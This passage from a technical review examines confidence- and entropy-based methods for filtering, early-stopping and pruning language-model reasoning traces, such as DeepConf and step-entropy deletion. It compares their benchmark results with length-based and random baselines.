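The online version saves tokens by stopping low-confidence traces partway. For each question, the model first writes 16 complete warm-up traces. DeepConf-low sets a threshold that only the top 10% of these would pass, while DeepConf-high sets one that 90% would pass. The model then writes more traces, and the software stops any trace whose current window average falls below the threshold and excludes it from the vote.

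The version that halts traces early uses the lowest-window score because that score can't rise as a trace continues. If the threshold is 15 and a window averages 14.8 at token 6,000, the finished trace would score at most 14.8. The same filter would discard it anyway, so halting it early doesn't change which traces are kept. A mean or final-stretch score could still rise above the threshold, so neither shows when it is safe to stop.

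With 16 warm-up traces, the top 10% is one or two traces, so the DeepConf-low threshold is rough. Accuracy with 8, 16 or 32 warm-up traces still usually stayed within about a point of the offline filter's.

A second rule stops all sampling once one answer holds at least 95% of the total vote weight. The table shows how many millions of tokens each rule saves on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

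| Model and share kept | All 512 traces | With halting | With halting and the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, top 10% | 355 | 151 | 78 |
| Qwen3-32B, top 10% | 200 | 140 | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B, top 90% | 200 | 194 | 88 |

In the last row, halting saved only 3% of the tokens, and the 95% rule accounts for almost all of the remaining savings. A plain majority vote could use a similar rule without any token probabilities, as earlier methods did. The majority-voting baseline always generated the full number of traces, so the published savings overstate what confidence contributes.

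The savings also depend on allowing many traces. With a limit of 32, half the traces were warm-up traces that had to run to the end. For Qwen3-32B with DeepConf-low, adding the 95% rule cut tokens by 15% at that limit, compared with 53% at a limit of 512.

### Results with 512 traces

Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 complete traces for each problem in advance. For each run, they drew a fresh set of up to 512 traces from this pool, and they averaged the results over 64 runs. Averaging removes most of the random variation caused by the choice of traces, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing on few problems, since a year of AIME has only 30.

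DeepConf's best-known result is 99.9% on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, against 97.0% for majority voting, an average difference of less than one question out of 30. The offline version achieved this using the final-stretch score and the top tenth of traces. The largest token saving, 84.7%, comes from a different version, DeepConf-low, which used 49 million tokens instead of 323 million on the same test and scored 97.9%.

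The next table shows how much the effect of keeping the top tenth varied. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Model and test | Majority vote | Top tenth by mean | Top tenth by lowest window | Top tenth by final stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 84.3% | 79.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 93.2% | 90.1% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
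| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 80.3% | 92.0% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 74.0% | 77.9% | 75.7% |

Filtering by mean confidence raised DeepSeek-8B's score on HMMT 2025 by almost 15 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by almost 13. The losses occur when the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer. For example, if 300 of 512 traces are right, a plain vote returns the right answer, but if 30 of the 51 most confident traces make the same mistake, a vote among those 51 will probably return the wrong one.

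With the lowest-window score, keeping the top 10% of traces helped in 12 of 20 pairings of a model with a mathematics test, by up to 9.4 points, and hurt in the other eight, by up to 4.7. The average gain was 1.2 points. Keeping the top 90% was much safer but had a much smaller effect, between −0.2 and +0.7 points.

No single share of traces was best to keep in every case. For DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, accuracy rose each time the filter became stricter, but for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 it fell from 82.7% when the top 90% of traces were kept to 77.9% when only the top 10% were. To choose the share for a new kind of problem, a user would need a set of questions with known answers.

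### The length audit

Fu and colleagues did not compare their scores with the simplest alternative, which is to prefer shorter traces. Earlier work had found that when a model answers the same question several times, its shorter traces are right more often. A confidence score could therefore appear to detect errors only because it tends to be lower for long traces.

In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The model wrote 16 traces for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems, 8,000 in total, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per trace. Mallappa calculated AUROC by comparing only finished traces for the same problem, so it covers only problems with both right and wrong answers.

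| | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed problems | 31 | 96 |
| AUROC of the lowest-window score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| AUROC of ranking by shortness | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| AUROC of the lowest-window score with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

On MATH-500, ranking by shortness beat the confidence score by 0.130 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.257). On GSM8K, the two performed about equally. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts a trace's score from the logarithm of its length, relative to other traces for the same problem, then ranked the traces by the difference between their actual and predicted scores. This ranking was no better than chance on either test, and the same was true of mean confidence.

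This calculation removes everything that confidence and length have in common. A model that is struggling may both write more and be less confident in each token, in which case low confidence does reflect the struggle. But the token count reflects it too, is trivial to compute, and is available even for closed models, because their providers charge by the token.

Confidence fluctuated more from one token to the next in wrong traces than in right ones. A score based on this fluctuation was the one part of the signal that remained after controlling for length, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both tests. But adding the score to a ranking by length did not improve the ranking.

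The audit is also relevant to the idea that sharp drops in confidence around words like "wait" lead to errors. Confidence fell by about one standard deviation at such words and recovered over about 50 tokens in both right and wrong traces. But wrong traces contained more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens on MATH-500 compared with 5.8 in right traces.

Filtering traces by any of the scores did not reliably improve the majority vote. MATH-500 left almost no room for improvement. The majority vote was right on 92.0% of problems and at least one of the 16 traces was right on 92.5%, so a perfect filter could have fixed only one more problem out of 200. GSM8K is a better test, because the majority vote was right on 91.0% of problems and at least one trace was right on 98.0%. Filtered votes on GSM8K ranged from 87.7% to 93.3%, but no score gave a consistent gain across the different shares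 of traces kept.

Mallappa then simulated early stopping, using four traces per problem as a warm-up and applying a stopping rule to the other 12. The rules included moving averages and CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a sustained drop. CUSUM adds up how far each token's confidence falls below the warm-up average, reduces the total when confidence recovers, and stops the trace if the total passes a limit. The baseline was generating fewer traces and letting them all finish.

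| Method, MATH-500 | Accuracy at 70% of the full token cost |
|---|---|
| Fewer traces | 90.8% |
| CUSUM | 89.4% |
| 2,048-token window | 88.7% |

With half the full compute, generating fewer traces scored 90.0% and the best stopping rule scored 88.4%. On GSM8K, all of these methods were within 0.6 points of each other when using 40% to 70% of the full compute. The tests are too small to detect differences of less than about a point, so these results show no clear advantage for confidence-based stopping over generating fewer traces.

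### Why a longer trace has a lower minimum

The lowest-confidence window in a long trace usually has lower confidence than the one in a short trace, even if the two traces have similar confidence overall, because the long trace has more windows.

Averaging does not prevent this, because confidence drifts slowly, staying somewhat high or low over long stretches. A 2,048-token window smooths out the jitter between neighbouring tokens but keeps the drift, so a longer trace has more opportunities to drift down. If each token's confidence varied independently, averaging 2,048 of them would shrink the random variation by a factor of √2,048, or about 45, and the lowest window average would be only slightly below the rest.

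Mallappa checked this within single traces, where neither the problem's difficulty nor the answer's correctness can differ. On MATH-500, the lowest-window score fell by an average of 0.74 as the scored part of a trace grew from its first 2,048 tokens to its first 6,144. Shuffling the tokens' confidence values, which removes the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. A random signal with the same mixture of slow and fast variation fell by 1.10. Drift alone can therefore explain the whole effect, without the reasoning getting worse.

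A comparison among correct MATH-500 traces supports the same conclusion. Trace length had a rank correlation of −0.50 with the lowest-window score, but only −0.08 with mean confidence. Longer traces tended to have lower minimums, though their average confidence was hardly lower.

In the online version, every additional thousand tokens therefore gives a trace another chance to fall below the threshold, so the rule works partly as a soft limit on length. A hard limit is a poor substitute. In the early-stopping simulation, cutting every trace at a fixed number of tokens did far worse than the other methods because it removed long traces that would have reached the right answer.

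### How far the audit applies to DeepConf

The audit's traces were much shorter than DeepConf's. In the audit, 44% of finished traces on MATH-500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than the 2,048-token window. Such a trace has only one window, so its lowest-window score is its mean, and the argument about minimums doesn't apply to it. DeepConf's token totals for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 imply an average of about 21,000 tokens per trace, or ten times the window. (The same results put Qwen3-8B at about 18,000 tokens per trace on that test, well above the 6,500 implied by the 100 million tokens mentioned in the paper's introduction.) Longer traces could make the length effect stronger, but they could also contain more real lapses for a window to detect.

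Another difference is the token limit, which cut off 17.7% of the MATH-500 traces and so removed many of the longest from the comparison. With only 31 mixed problems, the margin of error is also wide. With the effect of length removed, the 95% interval for the lowest-window score runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so a modest independent signal remains possible. The top tenth of 16 traces is only one or two, so a vote among them is much less stable than one among the 51 that DeepConf keeps. Mallappa accepts that the results do not show that confidence filtering fails for larger models and harder problems.

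Some of DeepConf's results are also hard to explain by the lowest-window score's tendency to fall as traces get longer. On HMMT 2025, DeepSeek-8B gained more from the final-stretch score and from the mean than from the lowest-window score. The final-stretch score covers the same number of tokens in every long trace, and the mean has no built-in tendency to fall with length. Length could still matter indirectly if the longest traces are also the ones that end with low confidence.

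The evidence conflicts on whether it is better to generate fewer traces instead. Fu and colleagues varied the maximum number of traces from 32 to 512 and compared methods at equal accuracy. With DeepSeek-8B, DeepConf-low needed on average 63% fewer tokens than majority voting. Majority voting could also use fewer traces in this comparison, so the finding contradicts the audit's result, at least for that model. However, part of the saving comes from the 95% rule, and in 8 of the 20 pairings DeepConf-low failed to match majority voting's accuracy with fewer tokens.

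A direct test would be to keep the shortest 51 of each 512 traces, drawn from the same pool of 4,096 per problem, and count their votes. If that matched DeepConf, the token probabilities would be unnecessary. Without that comparison, DeepConf's results are good evidence that discarding traces can improve a vote, but much weaker evidence that confidence is the right way to choose which to discard.

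### Learning from the whole confidence sequence

A fixed score such as a mean or a minimum may miss patterns that a trained model could find. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) describes NeuralConf, a small neural network trained to predict whether a trace is right from only its last 2,048 top-k confidence values, without the question or the text. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model as in the audit generated 128 traces for each question. The table shows accuracy on 300 held-out questions per test, with the MMLU questions limited to science, mathematics and computing.

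| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Top tenth by lowest tenth | 92.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Top tenth by final stretch | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| Vote weighted by NeuralConf | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

On the three tests, NeuralConf's gains over majority voting come to about two questions, one question and two questions out of 300. Keeping only the most confident tenth of traces did worse than a plain vote on all three. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of traces, about 13 of 128. That may be part of the reason, but strict filtering also hurt in several of DeepConf's tests with 512 traces.

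The study only partly controls for length. One analysis uses only traces of at least 2,048 tokens, and another compares windows of exactly 64 tokens. Windows near the end of a trace distinguish correct traces from incorrect ones better than earlier windows do, and the number of tokens in the window cannot explain that trend. But the study includes no comparison with ranking traces by length, and NeuralConf may be able to infer the length of a short trace from where the trace's confidence values begin. Correct traces could also stand out partly because they come from easier questions, which tend to have shorter traces.

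Results from a small model may not hold for larger ones. In the study, confidence predicted correctness on ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, only slightly better than chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but considerably better for a 7-billion-parameter one.

### Confident traces with poor reasoning

A filter can also select traces that reach the right answer but contain poor reasoning. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on six problem sets, with 16 traces per problem. They scored each trace by the average probability of its least likely 10% of tokens and kept the top tenth of all traces for each model and problem set. GPT-4o-mini then graded a sample of these for consistency, logical flow, usefulness and factual accuracy, giving a score from 0 to 100.

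For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the score rose from 85.7 for the most confident half of traces to 88.5 for the most confident tenth. For Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, the score fell from 81.5 to 69.7. This difference was not visible in accuracy, because 79.3% of Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces were correct, slightly more than the DeepSeek model's 77.1%.

The cause was repetition. When asked how many pages a day someone reads if a 249-page book takes three days, Phi-4-Reasoning worked out the correct answer, 83, then repeated its final answer for about 8,600 characters. Repeated text is highly predictable, so it can raise even a score meant to focus on uncertain tokens. Suppose a 300-token solution has 30 tokens with a probability of 0.40 and the rest at 0.99. The least likely tenth of its tokens has an average probability of 0.40. If the model adds 2,700 repeated tokens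 at 0.99, the least likely tenth grows to 300 tokens, of which only 30 are uncertain, and the average rises to 0.93.

Length can bias a confidence score in either direction. Extra tokens tend to lower a minimum over windows, but predictable padding raises an average. DeepConf's final-stretch score would be especially vulnerable to a repetitive loop, because the repetition could fill the whole stretch. Repetition after a weak passage would not raise the lowest-window score.

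Pathak and colleagues also compared the most confident trace for a question with a randomly chosen one. Choosing by confidence improved reasoning quality in only four of the nine models. The average effect ranged from a gain of 7.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to a loss of 13.4 points for Phi-4-Reasoning.

One analysis controlled for length. Across the 54 pairings of a model with a test, the Filtered Reasoning Score had a correlation of 0.49 with the benefit from choosing traces by confidence. Adjusting for trace length, vocabulary and repetition reduced the correlation to 0.31, which suggests that the score measures more than style. However, this analysis compares models and tests, so it does not address the question raised in the audit of whether confidence identifies the correct traces for the same problem any better than length does.

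## Removing steps from a finished trace

DeepConf keeps or discards whole traces. Other methods use token probabilities to delete individual steps from a trace. The usual argument is that a step is redundant if the model could easily predict it, but a step that is redundant in this sense can still be essential in another.

### Predictable, removable and unneeded steps

A step is predictable if the model gives its tokens high probabilities given everything before it. It is removable if the model still gives the same answer when given the finished trace without that step. It is unneeded if the model could have reached the answer without writing it.

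*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) defines the minimal core of a trace as the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's prediction. It treats deletion as a test of the model's behaviour, which may not reveal its internal computation. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also uses removal, but treats importance as continuous instead of dividing steps into essential and useless ones.

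*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) comes closer to measuring which steps are unneeded. It defines the redundancy of a correct trace as the largest share of steps that one can cut from the end and still get the correct answer from the model. A trace with a redundancy of 0.8 could have stopped after a fifth of its steps. Cutting from the end is a fair test of whether the steps were needed, because the model wrote everything before the cut without them. A step deleted from the middle may have been needed even if the answer stays correct, because later steps may still contain its results.

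The invented steps below show how the three properties come apart.

| Step | Predictable? | Removable? | Unneeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "462 = 3 × 147 + 21", followed by "147 = 7 × 21 + 0" | Yes | Yes, the next line repeats 21 | No, the next line builds on it |
| "17 × 24 = 408", the last line before the answer | Yes | No, if the model can't multiply in one go | No, for the same reason |
| "Let r = 147", with r in every later line | No | No, the later lines would make no sense | Yes, the model could have kept writing 147 |
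| An abandoned attempt to list the factors of 462 | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the three properties guarantees either of the others. A method that deletes predictable steps therefore needs separate evidence that those steps can be removed. Even if they can, the model may not have been able to skip them.

There is good evidence that much of the text late in a trace is unnecessary. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), cutting the final segment of each trace removed 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. A much earlier cut removed 67.4% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Both cuts removed the end of the trace, so they provide little evidence about predictable steps in the middle.

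### Step entropy

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, delete the most predictable steps wherever they occur. Their method has four stages:

1. The model writes a full trace, and software splits it into steps at blank lines.
2. The software adds up the token entropies in each step.
3. It replaces the 80% of steps with the lowest totals with a placeholder, "[SKIP]".
4. The model reads the question and the shortened trace, then writes its final answer.

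For a step S with M tokens, the score is:

step entropy = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_M

Step entropy is a sum over tokens, so deleting the steps with the lowest entropy tends to remove short steps as well as confident ones. Ten tokens at 0.5 bits each total 5 bits, while 100 tokens at 0.1 bits each total 10, so the method deletes the short step first even though its entropy per token is higher. Li and colleagues recognise this bias and propose dividing by the number of tokens, but the deletion procedure they describe uses the sum. The bias helps explain why deleting 80% of the steps removes only about 40% of the tokens on hard problems, which means the remaining steps are on average about six times as long as the deleted ones.

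The table shows accuracy before and after deletion, with the share of reasoning tokens saved in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 78.54% → 80.82% (1.3%) | 88.17% → 88.17% (29.7%) | 63.33% → 56.67% (36.3%) | 35.71% → 35.71% (37.0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 82.64% → 84.00% (1.9%) | 84.37% → 82.16% (30.6%) | 65.52% → 58.62% (43.5%) | 58.62% → 51.72% (39.8%) |
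| Qwen3-8B | 94.46% → 94.39% (16.2%) | 91.37% → 91.13% (27.0%) | 79.31% → 81.48% (44.9%) | 76.92% → 76.00% (41.1%) |
| QwQ-32B | 94.09% → 93.56% (17.7%) | 92.35% → 91.75% (33.2%) | 79.13% → 74.07% (55.1%) | 66.67% → 65.52% (43.4%) |

Removing steps saved almost no tokens for the DeepSeek models on GSM8K, where the 7B model's traces averaged only 298 tokens. Such short traces probably contain few blank lines and therefore few separate steps to delete.

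The larger savings on AIME often came with lower accuracy. The 7B model's drop from 63.33% to 56.67% on AIME 2024 is two questions out of 30, which could be chance, but the 14B model also lost about two questions on each year's test. Qwen3-8B's apparent gain on AIME 2024, from 79.31% to 81.48%, may only reflect some questions being left out of the count. No whole number of correct answers out of 30 gives either percentage, but 23 out of 29 and 22 out of 27 do, so the model may have answered one fewer question correctly after deletion.

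Larger samples give a more precise estimate. For the 7B model, deletion lowered accuracy from 63.74% to 62.17% on about 40,000 problems from the DeepScaleR collection of mathematics training problems, and from 48.39% to 47.31% on about 90,000 problems from another collection. The average loss is small but probably not due to chance.

Some of the tests are too easy to show whether the remaining steps matter. With no reasoning trace, QwQ-32B still scored 93.86% on GSM8K, slightly more than with the shortened trace. On AIME 2024, which is more informative, the model scored 62.07% with no trace, 74.07% with the shortened trace and 79.13% with the full one, so the shortened trace kept about 70% of the full trace's gain in accuracy.

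Removing steps from a finished trace doesn't reduce the computation needed for the original answer, because the model has to write the whole trace before the software can score it. The shortened traces are mainly useful as examples for training a model to skip steps itself.

### What the information bound proves

Li and colleagues justify their method with a bound from information theory:

I(S; A | all other steps) ≤ H(S | earlier steps)

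The left side is the mutual information between the step S and the answer A given all the other steps, which measures how much S reduces the remaining uncertainty about A. The right side is the step's entropy. The inequality holds because a step can't provide more information about the answer than the step itself contains, and knowing the later steps can only reduce that amount on average.

The bound is correct, but it applies to an average over all the steps the model might have written, while the method scores only the step it did write. Suppose a model gives "+" a probability of 0.99 and "−" a probability of 0.01 at some position. That position adds 0.08 bits to the step's score whichever sign the model writes, even if it samples the wrong one and the error determines the answer. Such errors are rare enough to contribute little to the average, but a particular trace may still contain one.

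The bound also becomes very loose when it covers many steps, because it adds their entropies. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 numbers, so it contains at most about 10 bits of information. On AIME 2024, the method removed about 5,750 tokens from the 7B model's average trace. Even if those tokens averaged only 0.01 bits of entropy, the total would be about 57 bits, so the bound would not rule out that the deleted steps contained all the information about the answer.

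A more basic problem is that the bound measures information, not computation. The line "17 × 24 = 408" adds no information for anyone who can multiply, because 17 and 24 already determine the result. A model may still need to write it down, because it can do only a limited amount of calculation per token.

Under greedy decoding, the question determines the entire trace, so no step adds information in this sense. The same reasoning would justify deleting every step, even though models often answer hard questions much better with a trace than without one, as QwQ-32B did on AIME 2024.

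### Comparison with random deletion

Li and colleagues tested whether it matters which steps are removed, using the 7B model on 50 DeepScaleR problems. When they deleted the lowest-entropy steps first, accuracy held steady until 80% of the steps were gone. With random deletion, it began to fall at 40%. Deleting the highest-entropy steps first lowered accuracy immediately, and beyond 40% the model did worse than with no reasoning at all.

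The comparison matches the number of steps deleted, not the amount of text, so it may overstate the advantage of the entropy rule. Deleting 40% of the steps at random removes about 40% of the tokens, and the entropy rule removes roughly the same share when it deletes 80% of the steps. Measured in tokens, accuracy may therefore have begun to fall at about the same point under both rules. Deleting the highest-entropy steps removes text much faster because those steps tend to be long.

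*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing which sentences to keep from a trace when each method keeps the same number of tokens. The researchers tested six models from the GPT-OSS, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, and three years of AIME. They sampled up to eight traces per question and scored each sentence by its mean token entropy. They then selected sentences from lowest entropy up, from highest entropy down, or at random, until they reached a fixed number of tokens, from 1% to 90% of the trace. The model read the kept sentences in their original order and had to answer immediately.

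The next table gives results for AIME 2025. The random column shows the share of full-trace accuracy that the model kept, averaged over the whole range of trace lengths. The other columns show the difference from random in percentage points. Keeping unconfident sentences most closely matches step entropy, which deletes confident steps.

| Model | Random sentences | Confident sentences kept | Unconfident sentences kept |
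|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 93.0% | −0.1 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.2% | +1.1 | −6.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 77.7% | −0.1 | −8.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.4% | −12.4 | −5.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.2% | −12.9 | −6.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.2% | −2.3 | −8.2 |

Neither keeping the confident sentences nor keeping the unconfident ones was reliably better than keeping sentences at random. Keeping unconfident sentences did worse than random selection for every model on all three years of AIME, and on the other tests the difference ranged from −5 to +3 points. Keeping confident sentences helped in a few cases, by up to 2 points over the full range of fractions kept and by up to 7 when the model could keep at most 30% of the trace.

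Keeping the sentences with the most digits sometimes worked much better than random deletion. For Gemma 4 E4B on AIME 2026, it scored 16 points higher, and 36 points higher when at most 30% of the trace remained. For both GPT-OSS models, it did worse than random deletion on most tests. The Gemma result still suggests that a sentence's content can matter even when its entropy doesn't.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

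| | Step entropy study | Random-deletion study |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Paragraph | Sentence |
| Score | Total token entropy | Mean token entropy |
| Comparison with random matches | Number of steps | Number of tokens |
| Deleted text | Placeholder | Nothing |
| Room for the answer | No limit described | At most 64 tokens |
| Evidence for the comparison | One model, 50 problems | Six models, six tests |

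The different matching is the most likely explanation, because it alone could have made random deletion look worse. The limit on answer length may matter too. A model can redo a deleted easy calculation in a long answer but not in 64 tokens, so a tight limit penalises deleting routine arithmetic. The placeholder probably matters little. Li and colleagues found no difference between using it and removing the text when they deleted 80% of the steps, and a difference of one problem out of 50 when they deleted 90%.

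The choice of models could also contribute, since the random-deletion study tested none from DeepSeek. Rerunning the original 50-problem test with matched token counts would help separate these explanations. For now, the random-deletion study provides stronger evidence, and entropy has no proven advantage for choosing which steps to delete.

*When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) also found that, when whole steps were removed, scoring them by entropy, negative log-likelihood or a trained text compressor called LLMLingua-2 led to similar accuracy. The sets of steps kept under each score overlapped by 70–80%, but the sets deleted differed substantially. The study interprets this as a shared backbone surrounded by interchangeable steps. However, some of the overlap may simply reflect how many steps each score keeps. Two random selections of 80% of the steps would overlap on average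 by about 67% among kept steps and only 11% among deleted ones.

Random deletion may also work well because traces often state the answer several times, and the model needs only one surviving mention to copy. If ten sentences state the answer and each has a 20% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 89%. Neither study describes a test with every mention of the answer removed, like the one Welch and colleagues ran for questions about images. A trace that still works after heavy deletion may therefore contain little more than its conclusion.

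### Deleting tokens instead of steps

Deleting individual tokens usually does more harm than deleting whole steps. Li and colleagues compared the two with the 14B DeepSeek model. Accuracy held when they removed up to 40% of the tokens by deleting whole low-entropy steps, but dropped significantly once they had removed 20% by deleting individual low-entropy tokens. They attribute the drop to broken sentences, which the model can no longer follow.

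Another cause may be the loss of numbers. Models tend to be more confident about digits than about ordinary words, partly because there are few candidates, so a rule that deletes low-entropy tokens will remove many digits. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* reports that deleting tokens based on probability scores also often removes numbers and operators along with filler words.

The reverse rule, keeping low-entropy tokens, seems to work well in mathematics. In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, this rule beat random selection by 33 points for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, but neither GPT-OSS model showed a similar gain on AIME. When the researchers excluded numerals, Qwen3-4B's advantage disappeared and its accuracy fell to almost zero. On GPQA Diamond, where numerals matter less, the rule beat random selection by only 4 points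 for the same model.

But numerals alone were not enough, since they include results without showing what those results refer to. One question asked for the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27. When only a tenth of the trace was kept, the model answered 27 from the low-entropy tokens but 729 from the numerals, even though "27" appeared several times among them.

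The researchers then restored the missing context inside the model. They ran the model on the full trace and saved its activations, the internal numbers it computes at each position and layer. When the model read the shortened trace, they replaced its activations at the kept positions with the saved ones. The table shows how much of the trace the six models needed, on average, to retain at least 90% of their full accuracy on AIME 2025.

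| Tokens kept | Text alone | With original activations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Low entropy | 47% | 22% |
| High entropy | 93% | 78% |
| Numerals | Never reached | 9% |
| Low entropy, without numerals | Never reached | 70% |

When the kept tokens retained their original activations, numerals were the most efficient tokens to keep. This supports the idea that numerals account for the apparent advantage of low-entropy tokens. It doesn't show that the other 91% of the trace was unneeded, because the model computed the saved activations with the deleted text still in context. A kept numeral's activations can therefore contain information from deleted steps. The procedure also saves no computation, since it requires a pass over the full trace.

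Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, measured importance by deleting tokens one at a time. Their method, greedy pruning, tries removing each remaining token, recalculates the likelihood of the rest of the trace and the answer, and deletes the token whose removal leaves that likelihood highest. It then repeats the process on the shorter text:

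score after deletion = log P(remaining reasoning, answer | question)

In 1,000 GSM8K traces whose tokens were sorted by function, greedy pruning kept numbers and mathematical symbols far more often than random deletion would, and removed pronouns and similar references early. Deleting the most predictable tokens removed many numbers and symbols early and kept more of the narration. Weaker models trained on the greedily pruned traces were more accurate at every length than those trained on traces shortened by predictability or at random.

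This pattern is partly due to the score. Deleting an unlikely token removes its low probability from the total, so the method tends to delete low-confidence text and keep predictable digits. The researchers also tried a score that includes only the likelihood of the answer, which avoids this tendency. With this score, the method still kept symbols more often than random deletion would, but the preference was weaker, and models trained on the shortened traces were less accurate.

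A token's importance also changed as neighbouring tokens were deleted. Rankings from the full trace predicted later deletions less well than rankings recalculated during the deletion process. This is a problem for methods such as step entropy, which score every step once and then delete most of them together.

Recalculating takes a lot of compute. Removing 30% of the tokens from 8,000 GSM8K traces took about 20 hours on eight H100 GPUs, although the traces averaged only about 250 tokens. The study did not include large reasoning models, whose traces can be many times longer.

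### First words and attention

One way to use confidence without scoring every token is to look only at how a step begins. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning the Unsurprising*, score each step in a programming trace by the surprisal of its first token:

first-token surprisal = −log p(first token | everything before it)

A low value means that the model gave the step's opening a high probability. The method deletes the steps with the lowest values until the trace fits a token limit, so it would keep a recheck that opens with a low-probability "Wait".

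Before this stage, another language model removes digressions. It writes a direct solution from the question and answer, then uses that solution to choose which original steps to keep. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on the resulting traces and tested it on 268 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest questions.

| Training traces | Accuracy | Average tokens written |
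|---|---|---|
| Unshortened | 30.97% | 8,289 |
| Guided deletion only | 31.72% | 8,061 |
| First-token surprisal only | 35.07% | 7,735 |
| Both stages | 36.19% | 6,035 |

First-token surprisal accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. It also did slightly better than a method based on perplexity, which reached 33.58%. But the comparison doesn't include deleting whole steps at random, and shorter training traces may help regardless of which steps are removed. The unshortened traces averaged 13,023 tokens, but the test allowed only 10,000, so a model that learned to imitate them would often reach the limit before finishing. Training on the output of both stages, which averaged 3,178 tokens, would reduce that problem even if the method had chosen the steps badly.

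Other methods use attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. *Think Right* (Singh, Chen et al., 2025) introduced TRAAC, which shortens traces during reinforcement learning. TRAAC measures the attention from the marker that closes the reasoning to each earlier step. It deletes the steps with the least attention, and deletes more on problems that the model usually solves. The model then answers again from the remaining steps. Training rewards the model for correct answers and for shorter traces.

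Singh and colleagues also tried replacing attention with confidence. For each token, they calculated:

confidence = 1 − H / log k

One method computes the entropy H over the k most likely tokens, averages it across each step, and deletes the least confident steps. Step-entropy pruning also uses entropy, but it deletes the most confident steps.

| Method | What it deletes first | Confident or unconfident text |
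|---|---|---|
| Step entropy | Steps with low total entropy | Confident |
| First-token surprisal | Steps with a predictable first token | Confident at the opening |
| TRAAC, confidence version | Steps with high average entropy | Unconfident |
| TRAAC, standard version | Steps with little attention | Either |

The next table gives accuracy for Qwen3-4B after training, with the average response length in thousands of tokens in brackets. AMC is a school mathematics competition easier than AIME. The second row shows a model trained with rewards only for correct answers and without deleting any steps.

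| Training | AIME | AMC | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.64% (9.2) | 68.19% (7.0) | 45.18% (7.6) |
| Correctness reward only | 44.36% (7.9) | 77.35% (5.5) | 46.29% (5.7) |
| Random steps deleted | 29.54% (6.5) | 66.74% (4.1) | 42.94% (3.2) |
| Least confident steps deleted | 32.35% (5.8) | 71.08% (3.4) | 47.0% (3.0) |
| Least attended steps deleted | 45.45% (6.7) | 79.52% (4.2) | 47.2% (4.2) |

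Deleting the least confident steps beat deleting random ones by an average of 3.7 points and gave shorter responses. Using attention instead of confidence to choose the steps added another 7.3 points, though on GPQA Diamond the two were almost equal and confidence gave shorter responses. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the correctness reward. Compared with that reward alone, the attention version mainly shortened responses without lowering accuracy, while the confidence version lost 12 points on AIME. The experiment did not test deleting the most confident steps, so it can't show whether they are safer to delete than the least confident ones.

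Further evidence suggests that attention helps identify which tokens matter. Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained a small network on attention patterns from just 200 GSM8K examples, and its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the likelihoods that greedy pruning calculates. In *CRISP*, Lan, Dai and Li (2026) deleted steps from GSM8K and MATH-500 traces and measured the perplexity of the final answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. Perplexity rose slowly when they deleted the least attended steps, faster when they deleted random steps, and sharply when they deleted the most attended ones.

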